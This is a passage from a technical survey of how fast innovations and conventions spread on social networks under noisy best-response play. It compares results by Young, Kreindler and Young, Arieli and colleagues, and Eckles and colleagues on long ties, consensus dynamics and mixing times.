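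The condition is extreme for people with many contacts. With four neighbours, + must be three times as good as −, and with 20 neighbours it must be 19 times as good. When the gain is below k − 2, the shape of the network matters again. Young compared two networks with a gain of 2/3 and the same 1.8% error rate, in which everyone except one hub has four neighbours. In one, the players form a branching tree whose end players are all neighbours of the hub. The other has a similar overall layout, but everyone except the hub belongs to a group of four mutual neighbours. The time for + to reach 99% of players and stay there grows without limit in the first network as players are added, but is under 25 revisions per player in the second.

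### Noise in a population where everyone meets everyone

The condition g > D − 2 holds at any low level of noise, but much smaller gains are enough if noise stays at a fixed, noticeable level. This is easiest to see when everyone reacts to the whole population, the case Ellison found to be extremely slow. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, working paper 2011, journal version 2013) works out when convergence is fast in this case.

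Because their version of the logit rule depends only on the share of others playing +, one number describes the noise: the initial error rate ε, the probability that a player picks + when nobody else does. If ε is 5%, the odds of picking + are 1 to 19 at the start, and at a share x they are

19^((2+g)x − 1) to 1.

The probability that a revising player picks + is f(x), where x is the share of players currently using it. In a large population, everyone revises about once per unit of time, and a fraction f(x) of those who revise pick +, so x changes at the rate f(x) − x. Adoption therefore rises when f(x) is greater than x and falls when it is smaller.

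With a gain of 0.5 and an initial error rate of 5%, the function crosses the diagonal at shares of about 10%, 25% and 99%. Starting from zero, adoption climbs to 10% and stays near that level until chance carries it past 25%. By the standard formula for such one-dimensional processes, the wait grows by a factor of about e for every 90 additional players, so it is negligible with 100 players, long with 1,000 and too long to observe in practice with 10,000. With a gain of 1, the function stays above the diagonal until nearly everyone has adopted, and adoption rises steadily from the start.

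Each gain therefore has a critical noise level, below which the wait grows exponentially with the population and above which it is bounded. The following values come from requiring the function to lie above the diagonal.

| Initial error rate ε | Payoff gain above which a fully mixed population is fast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6.1 |
| 2% | 2.9 |
| 5% | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 12% or more | any positive gain |

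The last row follows from a short calculation. With no gain, the response function passes through the point where both shares are one half, and its slope there is half the natural logarithm of the odds against an initial error. When ε is 12%, this slope is 1, so the function is tangent to the diagonal at that point, and any gain raises it above the diagonal there.

Kreindler and Young estimate that, at an error rate of around 5%, most players adopt the better action within about 20 to 50 revisions each, similar to the wait on networks of small, close-knit groups. Fast change therefore does not require local interaction if people err often enough. The payoff gain required for fast change rises steeply as errors become rarer, from less than 1 at an error rate of 5% to 6 at 1%.

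### A bound for every network

In a fully mixed population, the share of adopters is enough to describe the state. On a network, their placement also matters, because a share that would grow if adopters were mixed evenly might shrink if they were badly placed. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young bound the worst placement for a network where everyone has d neighbours and at most half the players are on +.

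1. One random player revises at a time. The expected change in the share of adopters, per unit of time, is the average of f over all players, each evaluated at the share of that player's own neighbours on +, minus the current share x.
2. The neighbours' shares average out to x itself, however the links run, because each adopter appears among the neighbours of exactly d players.
3. The average of f still depends on how the neighbours' shares are distributed around x, since f is S-shaped. Kreindler and Young therefore replace f by its convex lower envelope, the largest convex function that never exceeds it. The envelope follows f along its first, upward-curving part and then runs in a straight line to the value of f at x = 1.
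4. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). The expected change is therefore at least the envelope at x minus x, for every placement of the adopters.
5. Let μ be the height of the envelope above the diagonal at x = 1/2. If μ is positive, the envelope is at least 2μ(1 − x) above the diagonal at every smaller share. Adoption then tends to rise from every state with at most half the players on +.

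With a gain of 1 and an error rate of 5%, the envelope separates from f at a share of about 12% and equals 0.5055 at a share of one half, so μ is 0.0055.

A positive tendency to rise does not by itself bound the waiting time, because chance can still push adoption down. Kreindler and Young handle chance with a martingale argument, which treats the process like the fortune of a gambler in a favourable game. Subtract μ times the elapsed time from the share of adopters. The result never falls on average until the share reaches one half at some random time T. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, its expected value at time T is then at least its starting value, which is zero. The expected share at time T is therefore at least μ times the expected value of T. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the expected wait is at most

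1/μ.

On regular networks the rise is faster at the start, and the bound improves to 0.42/μ. A smooth rise at the guaranteed rate would take 0.35/μ, so there is little room to improve the bound further. In the example with a gain of 1, the bound falls from about 180 to about 76 revisions per player.

The 1/μ bound also covers networks with unequal degrees, but there it applies to the time until adopters hold half of all link ends. Step 2 holds in these networks only if each adopter is weighted by their number of neighbours. If one central player is everyone else's only neighbour, that player's adoption alone reaches the target.

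Kreindler and Young show that μ is positive on every network when the initial error rate is at least 5% and the gain exceeds 0.83. With a 5% error rate and a gain of 1.1, the wait is at most 60 revisions per player on any regular network. With a gain of 2, it is at most 55 on any network. In their example, a communication technology is twice as good as the old one, and its users reconsider once a week and err one time in ten at the start. Under their bound, wide adoption takes at most seven months on any network.

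These are upper limits, and Kreindler and Young stress that clustered networks can be faster. The bound is never below 2/ε, because the envelope cannot rise above the straight line from f(0), which is ε, to f(1), so μ is at most ε/2. The bound is therefore at least 40 revisions at an error rate of 5% and at least 2,000 at 0.1%, however large the gain.

Knowing the degrees can lower the required gain. If nobody has more than D neighbours, the share of adopting neighbours can only take values such as 1/D or 2/D, and the envelope needs to stay below f only at those points. When g exceeds D − 2, a single adopting neighbour makes f at least one half, so the envelope is the straight line from f(0) to f(1) and lies above the diagonal at one half. The method contains Young's condition as a special case and often needs a far smaller gain. For a player with 25 neighbours, Young's condition requires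 a gain above 23, while this method requires at most 0.83 if the initial error rate is 5%. Knowing the whole distribution of degrees adds little at this error rate. In Kreindler and Young's simulations of a network with a few large hubs and degrees between 5 and 5,000, the required gain falls only to 0.81.

### Directed and changing networks

The averaging in step 2 requires influence to be equally strong in both directions. Real influence often runs one way, and people gain and lose contacts while an innovation spreads. In *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019) prove a bound that allows for both. Each player gives the others weights, which need not be mutual and may change at any time, and responds to x, the weighted share of players on +. In their game, + has an advantage that even a lone adopter gets, and players get a bonus for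 matching a neighbour. The bias h is the advantage divided by the bonus.

Their argument starts from the response function r(x), which can come from almost any distribution of random shocks to payoffs. Below it they draw a supporting line L. The line ends at the same point as r at x = 1, never rises above r, and starts as high as possible at x = 0. Suppose the starting height L(0) is positive. Write the slope of the line as 1 − s, and let p be the share at which it crosses the diagonal. Then

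L(x) = s × p + (1 − s) × x.

A player who picks + with probability L(x) can be treated as tossing a coin with probability s and copying a neighbour with probability 1 − s. The coin lands on + with probability p, and the neighbour is chosen at random according to the weights. Since r is never below L, real play has at least as many adopters as this process, so an upper bound on the waiting time in this process also holds for real play.

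In the imaginary process, a player's present strategy traces back through a chain of copied neighbours to either a coin toss or the start of play. Everyone revises at the same average rate, so revisions occur equally often along the chain whichever players it passes through, and each revision is a coin toss with probability s. After an average of t revisions per player, a strategy therefore descends from a coin toss with probability 1 − exp(−st). This probability does not depend on the network, even if the network changes constantly.

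If every player's strategy descended from a separate toss, a share p of them would soon be on +. But thousands of players may have copied, directly or indirectly, from the same toss, and if it landed on − they are all on −. Arieli and colleagues use an inequality that Uriel Feige proved and Garnett sharpened. It implies that the tosses do at least as well as their average with probability at least 0.14p, however unequal their numbers of descendants. If the target share q has not been reached by the time enough players descend from tosses, the argument simply starts again. About 7.2/p attempts are enough on average, which gives an expected wait of at most

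(7.2 / L(0)) × (1 + ln(p/(p − q)))

for any target q below p.

This generality makes the numerical result weaker. The table applies the formulas to the logit rule with a gain of 2 and an error rate of 5%, where L(0) is 0.039 and p is 0.996. Waiting times are in revisions per player.

| Target share | Fixed two-way network, adopters weighted by degree (Kreindler and Young) | Any network, directed or changing (Arieli and colleagues) | Very large regular network (Arieli and colleagues) |
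|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52 | 317 | 18 |
| 90% | 269 | 624 | 60 |

The last column comes from a separate result for regular networks. On these networks, the imaginary process takes (1/s) × ln(p/(p − q)) as the population grows. The figures of 317 and 18 differ because the general bound must also cover networks in which most players copy from a few.

Arieli and colleagues also allow several innovations to compete. With normally distributed shocks, or shocks that produce the logit rule, the best innovation does worst when everyone who has not adopted it uses the second best. The bound then applies to the response function for the choice between those two.

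### Where the bounds fail

If L(0) is zero or negative, the imaginary process has no coin to toss and the bound disappears. This happens when the gain is small or errors are rare, so that the response function sags below the diagonal before it rises. Arieli and colleagues show that the wait can then be long. Take a regular network of n players with d neighbours each and a target share q with r(q) < q. The expected wait to reach q is at least

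exp(C × d)/n

for some positive constant C that does not depend on n or d.

On a regular network, the share of neighbours on +, averaged over all players, equals the population's share. So for the population to reach the target, some player must first have at least a share q of their neighbours on +. Until that happens, everyone who revises picks + with probability at most r(q), which is less than q. The chance that at least a share q of a player's d neighbours are on + is therefore no higher than if each were on + independently with probability r(q), and that chance shrinks exponentially in d. Dividing by n allows for any of the n players being the first.

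On the complete graph d is n − 1, so the wait grows exponentially with the population. If the degree is fixed, the formula gives no useful lower bound, because its value falls below one revision when n is large. No lower bound that grows with n could hold for every network of fixed degree. If the network consists of separate groups of d + 1 mutually linked players, each group reaches its long-run pattern, mostly on +, in a time that depends only on d, so the share of adopters rises as quickly with a billion players as with a thousand.

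The network therefore matters in a limited range of gains. At an initial error rate of 5%, every network is fast for gains above 0.83. For gains below 0.74, a fully mixed population is slow, and the wait grows with the population on some networks but not on others. At an error rate of 1%, a fully mixed population remains slow up to a gain of about 6, so the network matters for almost any realistic gain.

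These ranges also depend on the kind of error. The proofs require a response function that rises well before the adoption threshold, as the logit rule's does. Under uniform errors the response function is flat up to the threshold. If that flat level is 5%, a supporting line with a positive start exists only when the threshold is below 1/19, which requires a gain above 17. With a gain of 2, the logit rule brings half of any regular population to + within 55 revisions per player. Under uniform errors with the same initial rate, 1,000 players who all meet one another would get there only after a quarter of them were in error at the same moment, and the expected wait for that is more than 10^90 revisions per player.

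## The view that long-range links speed agreement

Random long-range links slow coordination in the low-noise theory, but they speed up the spread of disease because one long link can carry an infection to a region it would reach much later by passing only between neighbours.

Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, argued that long links no longer speed the spread of a behaviour when people adopt it only after several contacts have. If players on the ring have two neighbours on each side and adopt once two neighbours have, adopters need three links into the same spot to start a cluster far away. Two links convert one player, and the third gives the player beside it a second adopting neighbour. According to *Complex Contagions*, a summary from Centola's research group, the width of such a bridge (the number of links in it) matters more than its length,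 and long links can hinder spread as thresholds rise.

Dean Eckles, Elchanan Mossel, Amin Rahimian and Subhabrata Sen reached the opposite conclusion by adding a little noise, in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024). They advise encouraging links between distant groups, rather than between friends of friends, to help a behaviour spread. A short companion summary, *Long ties across networks accelerate the spread of social contagions*, was also published in 2024.

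### A ring with rewired links

In the model, everyone starts on − except for two adjacent players on +. Each round, a player on − adopts + if at least two neighbours are on +, adopts it with probability q if exactly one is, and stays on − if none are. Adopters never switch back. When each player has four neighbours and the payoff gain is 1, two is also the smallest number of neighbours on + that makes + the better reply.

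The two networks compared have an average of four links per player. On the intact ring, each player is linked to the two nearest players on each side. On the rewired ring, each player keeps only the link to the nearest player on each side, and links between randomly chosen players replace the rest.

On the intact ring, the cluster gains a player at each end every round, so + reaches all n players in about n/2 rounds. Noise can at most halve this time, because no player adopts + without an adopting neighbour and links reach only two places along the ring. On the rewired ring, the player just outside the cluster usually has only one adopting neighbour, so without noise the cluster stops growing.

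With noise, the rewired ring overtakes the intact one. The proof allows adoption after a single contact only along the ring, which makes the task harder:

1. The first cluster grows by about 2q players per round.
2. A distant player adopts for certain if two of that player's long links lead into the cluster. When the cluster has ℓ players, about 2ℓ²/n players elsewhere are in this position.
3. That number reaches one when ℓ is about √(n/2), and a new cluster then starts far from the first.
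4. The new cluster grows in the same way, and pairs of links can now join a distant player to two different clusters. The number of clusters roughly squares in each period of about √n/q rounds, so very few periods are needed.
5. Once about n^(3/4) players have adopted, almost every stretch of √n players contains an adopter, and the remaining gaps fill within another √n/q rounds or so.

With high probability, the total time is below

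(4√n/q) × (log log n)².

The rewired ring is therefore faster in large populations if q shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. If we treat the growth as smooth, agreement takes about 0.56√n/q rounds. For 10,000 players and q = 5%, that is roughly 1,100 rounds, compared with at least 2,500 on the intact ring. The proven bound is much looser. At q = 5%, it is lower than the intact ring's minimum only for populations of more than about six million.

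The full model is faster still, because a single adopting neighbour can also trigger adoption across a long link. A player with one adopting neighbour adopts with probability q, and a player with two is certain to adopt. The spread is therefore at least as fast as an epidemic with infection probability q, which takes on the order of log n/q rounds on the rewired ring. In simulations with 1,000 players, the rewired ring was faster whenever q exceeded 0.0074, well below 1/√n ≈ 0.032.

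### Higher thresholds, grids and partial rewiring

If players need θ adopting neighbours, a distant player must have θ long links into the clusters. The first cluster then has to grow to about n^(1−1/θ) players, and the bound becomes

(4n^(1−1/θ)/q) × (log log n)².

A ring with θ neighbours on each side takes time proportional to n to reach agreement. Long links are sure to be faster if the noise level q is well above n^(−1/θ), which for a million players is 0.1% when θ is 2, 1% when θ is 3 and 6% when θ is 5. Long links need more noise to speed agreement on a square grid than on the ring, because clusters on a grid already grow in all directions. Eckles and colleagues prove that, with a threshold of two, random links bring agreement sooner than diagonal ones when q is well above n^(−1/4), or 3% for a million players.

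Rewiring only a few links can be harmful. If single contacts work only along the ring and the number of rewired links is far below √n, two long links almost never meet at the same distant player. Each missing short link leaves a break in the ring that the cluster takes 1/q rounds on average to cross. With η rewired links, where η is between √n and n, the time is of order

n^(3/2)/η + √n/q,

apart from the log log factors. The first term is the length a cluster needs before two of its sparser long links meet, and the second is the time spent crossing the breaks on the way.

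Long links can also help without noise if they are added to the short ones instead of replacing them. If every player keeps four ring neighbours and gains a few random links, a cluster of about n^(2/3) players usually has the three long links that Centola and Macy's bridge requires. Strategy + then reaches everyone in about n^(2/3) rounds, up to log log factors, whereas adding short links instead would leave the time proportional to n.

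### Simulations on real social networks

To test the effect beyond rings, Eckles and colleagues simulated the spread on 326 networks that other researchers had recorded.

| Source of the network | Networks | Median number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Villages in China, from a study of weather insurance | 175 | 52 |
| Villages in Uganda, friendship | 17 | 184 |
| Villages in Uganda, health advice | 17 | 184 |
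| Villages in southern India | 77 | 189 |
| Facebook friendships at small US colleges | 40 | 3,745 |

Each run began with two adopters and ended when 90% of people had adopted. A person with one adopting neighbour adopted 5% of the time, and a person with two always adopted. The researchers did 500 runs on each original network and on three altered versions: one with 10% of the links rewired at random, one with 10% more links added at random, and one with 10% more links, chosen mainly to join people who already shared contacts.

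Random rewiring shortened the average time in all five collections, and adding random links shortened it more than adding links between people with shared contacts. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more links at random shortened the time more than adding 25% more between people with shared contacts. The direction was the same for thresholds from two to five, when q was only 0.1%, and when people with enough adopting neighbours adopted only half the time. The reductions were smaller at higher thresholds.

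These simulations run the model on real networks, so they show that the ring result does not depend on the ring's geometry. They do not measure how quickly actual people adopted anything. Long links may also not be the only cause of the gain. A person with one contact can never have two adopting neighbours, so they have to wait for the 5% chance. Random links are more likely than local ones to give such people a second contact, which shortens the time to reach 90%. This cannot explain the whole gain, because random links also helped when people adopted once half their contacts had, and under that rule a person with one contact follows that contact immediately.

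The rule of half also matters because it makes the threshold in a coordination game a share of a player's neighbours, so an extra neighbour on − can keep the player from switching. In the main model the threshold is a fixed number of neighbours, so an extra link can never delay anyone.

Data on real adoption decisions support the assumption that one adopting contact is sometimes enough to make a person adopt. In the collected field studies, people with two adopting contacts were less than five times as likely to adopt as people with one, compared with twenty times as likely in the main simulations.

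### When adopters can switch back

The advantage of long links depends on adopters staying with +. Centola and Macy had also simulated players who sometimes adopted below the threshold, but their players reconsidered at every step, so early adopters usually abandoned + before others joined them. Long links still slowed the spread. Eckles and colleagues accept this and say that some inertia is critical to their result.

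They prove that it survives if adopters switch back with a small probability δ per round. The end of a cluster then moves forward with probability q and back with probability δ, so the cluster lengthens at a rate proportional to q − δ. A player inside the cluster who switches back still has two adopting neighbours and adopts again in the next round, unless a neighbour switches back at the same time. To make this rare, the proof requires δ to be far below 1/√n. In a population of a million, adopters must average much more than a thousand rounds before switching back.

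Players in a coordination game reconsider far more often. Under the logit rule on the rewired ring, with four neighbours each, g = 1 and β = 1, the last player in a cluster and the first player outside it both have one of their four neighbours on +, so each picks + with probability 0.21 when revising. The end of the cluster therefore moves forward with probability 0.21 and back with probability 0.79. It usually advances only if one adopting neighbour makes + the better reply, which requires a gain above 2. On the intact ring, the same two players each have two neighbours on +, and the end moves forward with probability 0.94. Rewiring removes the support a cluster needs to survive long enough to spread through its long links.

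If adoption is permanent, exponentially long waits are also impossible on any connected network. While anyone remains on −, at least one player on − has an adopting neighbour and will adopt within 1/q rounds on average. If two players start on +, everyone therefore adopts it within (n − 2)/q rounds on average. Montanari and Saberi's exponential waits on expanders thus depend on players being able to go back to −.

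The two results also assume different noise conditions. The energy-barrier formula applies to a fixed network as noise vanishes, whereas the long-links theorem applies to a growing population in which q falls slowly or stays constant. Even when adoption is permanent, the intact ring fills faster than the rewired ring if q is far below 1/n, because the wait for a single below-threshold adoption on the rewired ring is then longer than the time the intact ring takes to fill.

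| Can adopters switch back? | Adoption below the threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Never, or far less than once in n rounds | The intact ring is faster, at about n/2 rounds |
| Never, or with a probability far below 1/√n per round | With a probability well above 1/√n per round | The rewired ring is faster |
| At every revision | Rare, with a small payoff gain | The wait stays bounded on the ring and grows exponentially with the population on expanders |
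| At every revision | Frequent, with a large payoff gain | Near-consensus is fast on every network |

The first two rows fit decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a purchase or an enrolment. The other rows fit conventions that people can drop at the next meeting.

### Averaging one's neighbours

When players can choose any point on a scale instead of one of two strategies, well-connected networks help consensus even if everyone reconsiders all the time. In *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, Ghaderi and Srikant (2012) gave each player an opinion x_i between 0 and 1 and a cost equal to half the sum of (x_i − x_j)² over the player's neighbours j. Any state in which everyone agrees is an equilibrium, as in a coordination game. Each player's best response is the average of the neighbours' opinions, and when everyone repeatedly adopts that average, opinions converge to the average of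 the starting opinions, weighted by each player's number of neighbours.

The speed of agreement depends on λ₂, the second-largest eigenvalue of the averaging matrix. Each round multiplies differences of opinion by at most about λ₂, so the convergence time is of order 1/(1 − λ₂). This time does not grow with the population n on the complete graph, but grows as n² on the ring with one neighbour on each side.

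On a ring with an even number of players, pure averaging never settles, because odd-numbered and even-numbered players keep exchanging opinions. Ghaderi and Srikant solve this by letting players keep some weight on their own current view. If that weight is one half, differences in opinion fall to 37% of their original size in about 1,000 rounds on a ring of 100 players and about 100,000 rounds on a ring of 1,000. On a complete graph, they halve every round.

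Ghaderi and Srikant note that this ordering is the opposite of Ellison's and attribute the difference to how changes spread. An averaging player always moves part of the way when a neighbour changes, whereas a player in a two-strategy game switches only once enough neighbours have. Under averaging, the sum of squared differences across all links can also fall steadily to zero from any state of disagreement, so consensus never requires a player to act against their own interest.

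### Copying a random neighbour

Players can also reach agreement by each copying a randomly chosen neighbour without comparing payoffs, which computer scientists call pull voting. *New Bounds for General Graphs and Expanders* (Berenbrink, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about it. Neither strategy has an advantage under this rule, and the probability that + wins equals the share of all link ends held by its initial users.

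Suppose that everyone has d neighbours. A revision changes the number of players on + only if the reviser copies across a link between + and −, which happens with probability

2 × cut/(nd).

When a revision changes the number of players on +, that number is equally likely to rise or fall. A large cut therefore speeds up consensus here, while in the coordination game each link in the cut adds to the energy barrier. With half the players on +, about half of all revisions change the number on the complete graph. On a ring where each player has one neighbour on each side and the + players form a single arc, only a fraction 2/n do.

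The general bound for pull voting uses conductance, Φ, which is like expansion except that it divides the number of links leaving a group by its members' total degree. Consensus takes at most on the order of γn/Φ revisions per player, where γ is the average degree divided by the smallest. This bound is of order n on a regular expander and n² on the ring. Better connection helps, but pull voting on an expander is still slower than coordination on a ring, where the time to near-consensus does not grow with the population.

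Berenbrink and colleagues study discrete incremental voting, in which opinions are whole numbers from 0 to K. A player looks at a random neighbour and moves one unit toward that neighbour's opinion. They prove that the expected time to consensus, in revisions per player, is at most of order

(K log(Kn) + γn)/Φ².

On a regular network whose conductance stays above a constant, this bound improves on an earlier one of order Kn. For 10,000 players and K = 100, the two bounds are about 11,000 and 1,000,000, ignoring constants. Poor connection unavoidably slows agreement. If two halves of a network start at 0 and K with few links between them, each interaction between the halves moves one opinion by only one unit. On some networks of this kind, agreement takes at least on the order of K/Φ revisions per player.

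Expansion also keeps the outcome closer to the starting average. On a regular network, each change in the sum of all opinions is equally likely to be up or down, so after T single revisions the average has typically moved by at most about √T/n. Good expansion brings all opinions to within about one unit of each other before the average has moved far. The players then almost always agree on the whole number just above or just below the starting average, provided that K is small relative to n/log² n and the average is not too close to a whole number. The theorem requires expansion so strong that the number of neighbours must grow with the population, which excludes random regular graphs of fixed degree.

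Copying a majority is a less reliable way to reach agreement than copying one person. Berenbrink and colleagues mention a rule under which each player takes the median of their own opinion and those of two random neighbours. When only two opinions are possible, this is a majority vote among the three, and it does not always lead to agreement on general networks.

### What happens to a lone adopter

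In a network where everyone has four neighbours, these models differ even when only one player is on +. The table gives the average number of neighbours who would adopt + if each revised once while that player stayed on +, and the probability that the player gives up + when revising.

| Rule | Neighbours who adopt | Probability that the first player gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, 5% chance per contact | 0.2 | 0 |
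| Threshold of two with q = 5%, permanent adoption | 0.2 | 0 |
| Copying a random neighbour | 1 | 1 |
| Logit choice, g = 1, β = 1 | 0.84 | 0.995 |
| Logit choice, g = 1, β = 2 | 0.26 | nearly 1 |

In an epidemic or the permanent-adoption model, a lone adopter can wait indefinitely for its first follower, so links to new regions can only help. Under copying, gains and losses balance on average, and more links between the two sides make both more frequent. Under logit choice, the first adopter is likely to go back before anyone follows, increasingly so as noise falls. A long link then connects an early adopter to another player on −, which makes the adopter more likely to go back, whereas a short link might have connected it to another adopter.

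## How small the noise is

On a random graph where everyone has four neighbours and the payoff gain is 1, Kreindler and Young's bound implies that a majority adopts + within 18 revisions per player at an initial error rate of 5%, however large the population. Montanari and Saberi's formula gives a wait of exp(2βΓ*), where the barrier Γ* grows in proportion to the population because the gain is below 2. Both results are correct. Kreindler and Young fix the noise and let the network grow, while Montanari and Saberi fix the network and let the noise vanish.

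### One random graph between the two limits

With four neighbours, the share of neighbours on + can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1. At a 5% initial error rate, a revising player picks + with probability 0.05, 0.32, 0.81, 0.98 and 0.997 respectively. The three middle values lie above the straight line joining the first to the last, so that line is the envelope in Kreindler and Young's proof. When half the neighbours are on +, its value is 0.524. Its height above the diagonal there, μ, is 0.024, and their bound for regular networks, 0.42/μ, is just under 18. The calculation doesn't use the structure of the random graph, so it applies equally to a ring or a grid of degree four.

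As errors become rarer, the limiting case for the bound is a player with exactly one adopting neighbour. That player picks + with probability 1/(1 + R^(1/4)), where R is the odds against an initial error. The bound requires this probability to exceed about a quarter, so R must be below 81, which means an error rate above 1.2%. At lower error rates, some arrangements of adopters tend to shrink, and the method gives no bound.

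Play on a random graph need not pass through those worst arrangements. *Glauber dynamics for Ising models on random regular graphs* locates the change from fast to slow mixing for a version of the model that averages over the random links. Play mixes within about log n revisions per player above a critical bias, but takes exponentially long to mix below it if noise is low enough. The critical bias is the one above which play on an infinite tree has a single long-run pattern. For degree four and a gain of 1, the change occurs at β ≈ 1.43, or about one initial error in 2,000 revisions.

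| Initial error rate | β | Random graph of degree four, g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.55 | Half the players on + within 18 revisions each |
| 2% | 0.73 | Within 43 |
| 1.5% | 0.78 | Within 64 |
| 1.2% down to 0.05% | 0.82 to 1.43 | No network-free bound, but the averaged model still mixes fast |
| Below 0.05% | Above 1.43 | Mixing time of the averaged model grows exponentially with n |

As β grows, the critical bias on this tree approaches d − 2 per player. Small groups on a random regular graph also have close to d − 2 outside links per member, so the barrier grows with the population for any smaller bias. The two descriptions therefore agree as the noise goes to zero.

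### What the barrier formula leaves out at fixed noise

On the complete graph, the factors in the formula's o(β) term are easy to calculate. The chance that a share x of the players is on + depends on the energy of such a group and the number of groups of that size. That number is about exp(nS), where S = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x). When noise vanishes on a fixed network, the energy term grows without limit and the number of groups stays the same, so the energy alone determines the exponent. When the noise is fixed and the population grows, the energy term and the logarithm of the number of groups both grow in proportion to n.

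The next table shows how much each additional player adds to the logarithm of the wait on a large complete graph with g = 1.

| Initial error rate | From the energy barrier alone | With the number of groups included |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| 0.01% | 1.54 | 0.91 |

At an error rate of 1%, adding a hundred players multiplies the wait by about 10^7, whereas counting energy alone would give 10^33. At 5%, there are enough possible groups to offset the barrier completely, and adoption rises steadily from the start. Even at 0.01%, the barrier formula overstates the exponent by about two thirds.

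### Total payoff or average payoff

The two results also measure noise in different units. Under Montanari and Saberi's rule, the odds of picking + depend on a player's total payoff over all neighbours. Under Kreindler and Young's, they depend on the average payoff per neighbour. To convert one into the other, let a share x of a player's d neighbours be on +. The net push K is then d(h + 2x − 1), and since h = g/(2+g), the logarithm of the odds under the total-payoff rule is

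2βK = (4dβ/(2+g)) × ((2+g)x − 1).

Under the average-payoff rule, the logarithm of the odds is β_avg × ((2+g)x − 1). The two rules coincide for a player of degree d when

β_avg = 4dβ/(2+g).

If β stays fixed, the error rate falls steeply as the degree grows. With g = 1 and β = 0.55, a player whose neighbours all play − errs 5% of the time with four neighbours, 0.06% of the time with ten, and about once in six trillion revisions with forty.

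Kreindler and Young derive their rule from random payoff shocks that last one period and change the payoff from each of a player's interactions by the same amount. The total shock and the payoff difference between the strategies both grow in proportion to the number of neighbours, so that number cancels. The total-payoff rule fits a shock whose size does not depend on the number of neighbours. If each interaction had its own independent shock, the total shock would grow with the square root of the number of neighbours, and errors would become rarer with more neighbours, but more slowly than under the total-payoff rule.

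On the complete graph, the choice of rule changes how the wait grows with the population. With total payoffs, the logarithm of the low-noise wait is about

2βn²/(2+g)²,

and with average payoffs, after substituting d = n − 1, it is about

β_avg × n/(2(2+g)).

Doubling the population therefore quadruples the logarithm under one rule and doubles it under the other.

Several claims about degree depend on the same choice:

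- The factor for the number of neighbours in Dommers's exponent for random regular graphs disappears under average payoffs, as it does at a fixed error rate.
- On a ring with k neighbours on each side, the logarithm grows roughly as k² under total payoffs and as k under average payoffs. At an adoption threshold of 40%, going from one neighbour on each side to five multiplies it by 12.5 under the first rule and by 2.5 under the second.
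- Kreindler and Young's guarantee for every network requires the average-payoff rule. With total payoffs and a fixed β, players on a large complete graph almost never err, and the wait grows without limit.
- Under total payoffs, a hub with thousands of neighbours almost never adopts before they do. Under average payoffs, it tries + as often as anyone else.

The barrier formula also holds under average payoffs when all players have the same degree, but not on networks with hubs. It requires an energy function, which exists only if two neighbours' switches have equal effects on each other's log-odds. Under average payoffs, a switch by player i changes the log-odds of neighbour j by β_avg(2+g)/d_j, so a hub's switch affects a neighbour with few links much more than that neighbour's switch affects the hub.

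For a fixed degree, the choice of rule only rescales β, so it does not alter which regular networks are slow.

### Seeds that appear and spread

On rings and grids, the factors that the barrier formula leaves out speed up adoption. An adopting cluster can start anywhere, so doubling the population doubles the rate at which clusters form. Kreindler and Young attribute the spread on these networks to an innovation gaining independent footholds in many places. The effect on the waiting time can be calculated for a ring with one neighbour on each side and a gain of 1.

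1. A player surrounded by − adopts + at a rate of about exp(−8β/3).
2. At low noise, one of the two neighbours follows before the first adopter gives up about two times in three. Lasting clusters therefore start at a rate s of about (2/3) × exp(−8β/3) per player.
3. Each end of a lasting cluster moves outward at a speed v, which is close to one player per unit of time.
4. A player is still on − at time t only if no lasting cluster began close enough and early enough to have arrived. The expected number of such clusters is svt², so the share of players on − is about exp(−svt²).

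Half the ring plays + at time t = √(ln 2/(sv)). Because the rate s is under a square root, this time grows as exp(4β/3), which has half the exponent of the barrier formula.

| β | Barrier formula, exp(8β/3) | Revisions per player until half of a long ring is on + |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 207 | 16 |
| 3 | 2,981 | 57 |
| 4 | 42,900 | 213 |

The barrier formula's exponent is correct again when errors are so rare that one cluster fills the whole ring before a second appears. The wait is then about 1.5 × exp(8β/3)/n, which falls as the ring gets longer. On a ring of 1,000 players, this requires initial errors to be rarer than about one in 330,000.

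A large square grid of degree four has a barrier of 4 at the same gain, so lasting clusters start at a rate of about exp(−8β) per player. They then grow row by row, and the error that starts each new row has a probability of about exp(−4β/3). Rows start and spread along a side in the same way as clusters on the ring, so the side advances at a speed of about exp(−2β/3). In two dimensions, the expected number of clusters that could have reached a given player is proportional to sv²t³, and the typical wait is therefore about

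exp(28β/9),

compared with exp(8β) from the barrier formula. In Young's simulations of the grid with a gain of 1, nearly everyone adopted within 25 revisions. His error rate of 1.8% corresponds to β = 0.75, for which the barrier formula gives about 400.

Extra players do not help in this way on a random graph at low noise, because the larger the population, the larger a cluster must be to keep growing.

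### Bounds on mixing time

Mixing time, the time until play comes close to its long-run distribution from any start, provides another way to follow the effect of noise. Vincenzo Auletta, Diodato Ferraioli and several colleagues proved bounds that give the dependence on noise and population explicitly. They count single revisions and apply the precision parameter directly to payoffs. In the notation used here it is

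β_pay = 4β/(2+g),

which is β_avg divided by the degree.

For a two-player coordination game, *Mixing Time and Stationary Expected Social Welfare of Logit Dynamics* gives upper and lower bounds on the mixing time that are both exponential in the precision. When a match on − pays 1, the mixing time is of order 1 + exp(β_pay), which is roughly one divided by the probability that a revising player leaves − by mistake.

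*Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* extends this to any game with a potential. Let ΔΦ be the difference between the potential's largest and smallest values. With n players and two strategies each, the mixing time at every level of noise is at most

4n × exp(β_pay × ΔΦ) × (β_pay × ΔΦ + n ln 2 + ln 4).

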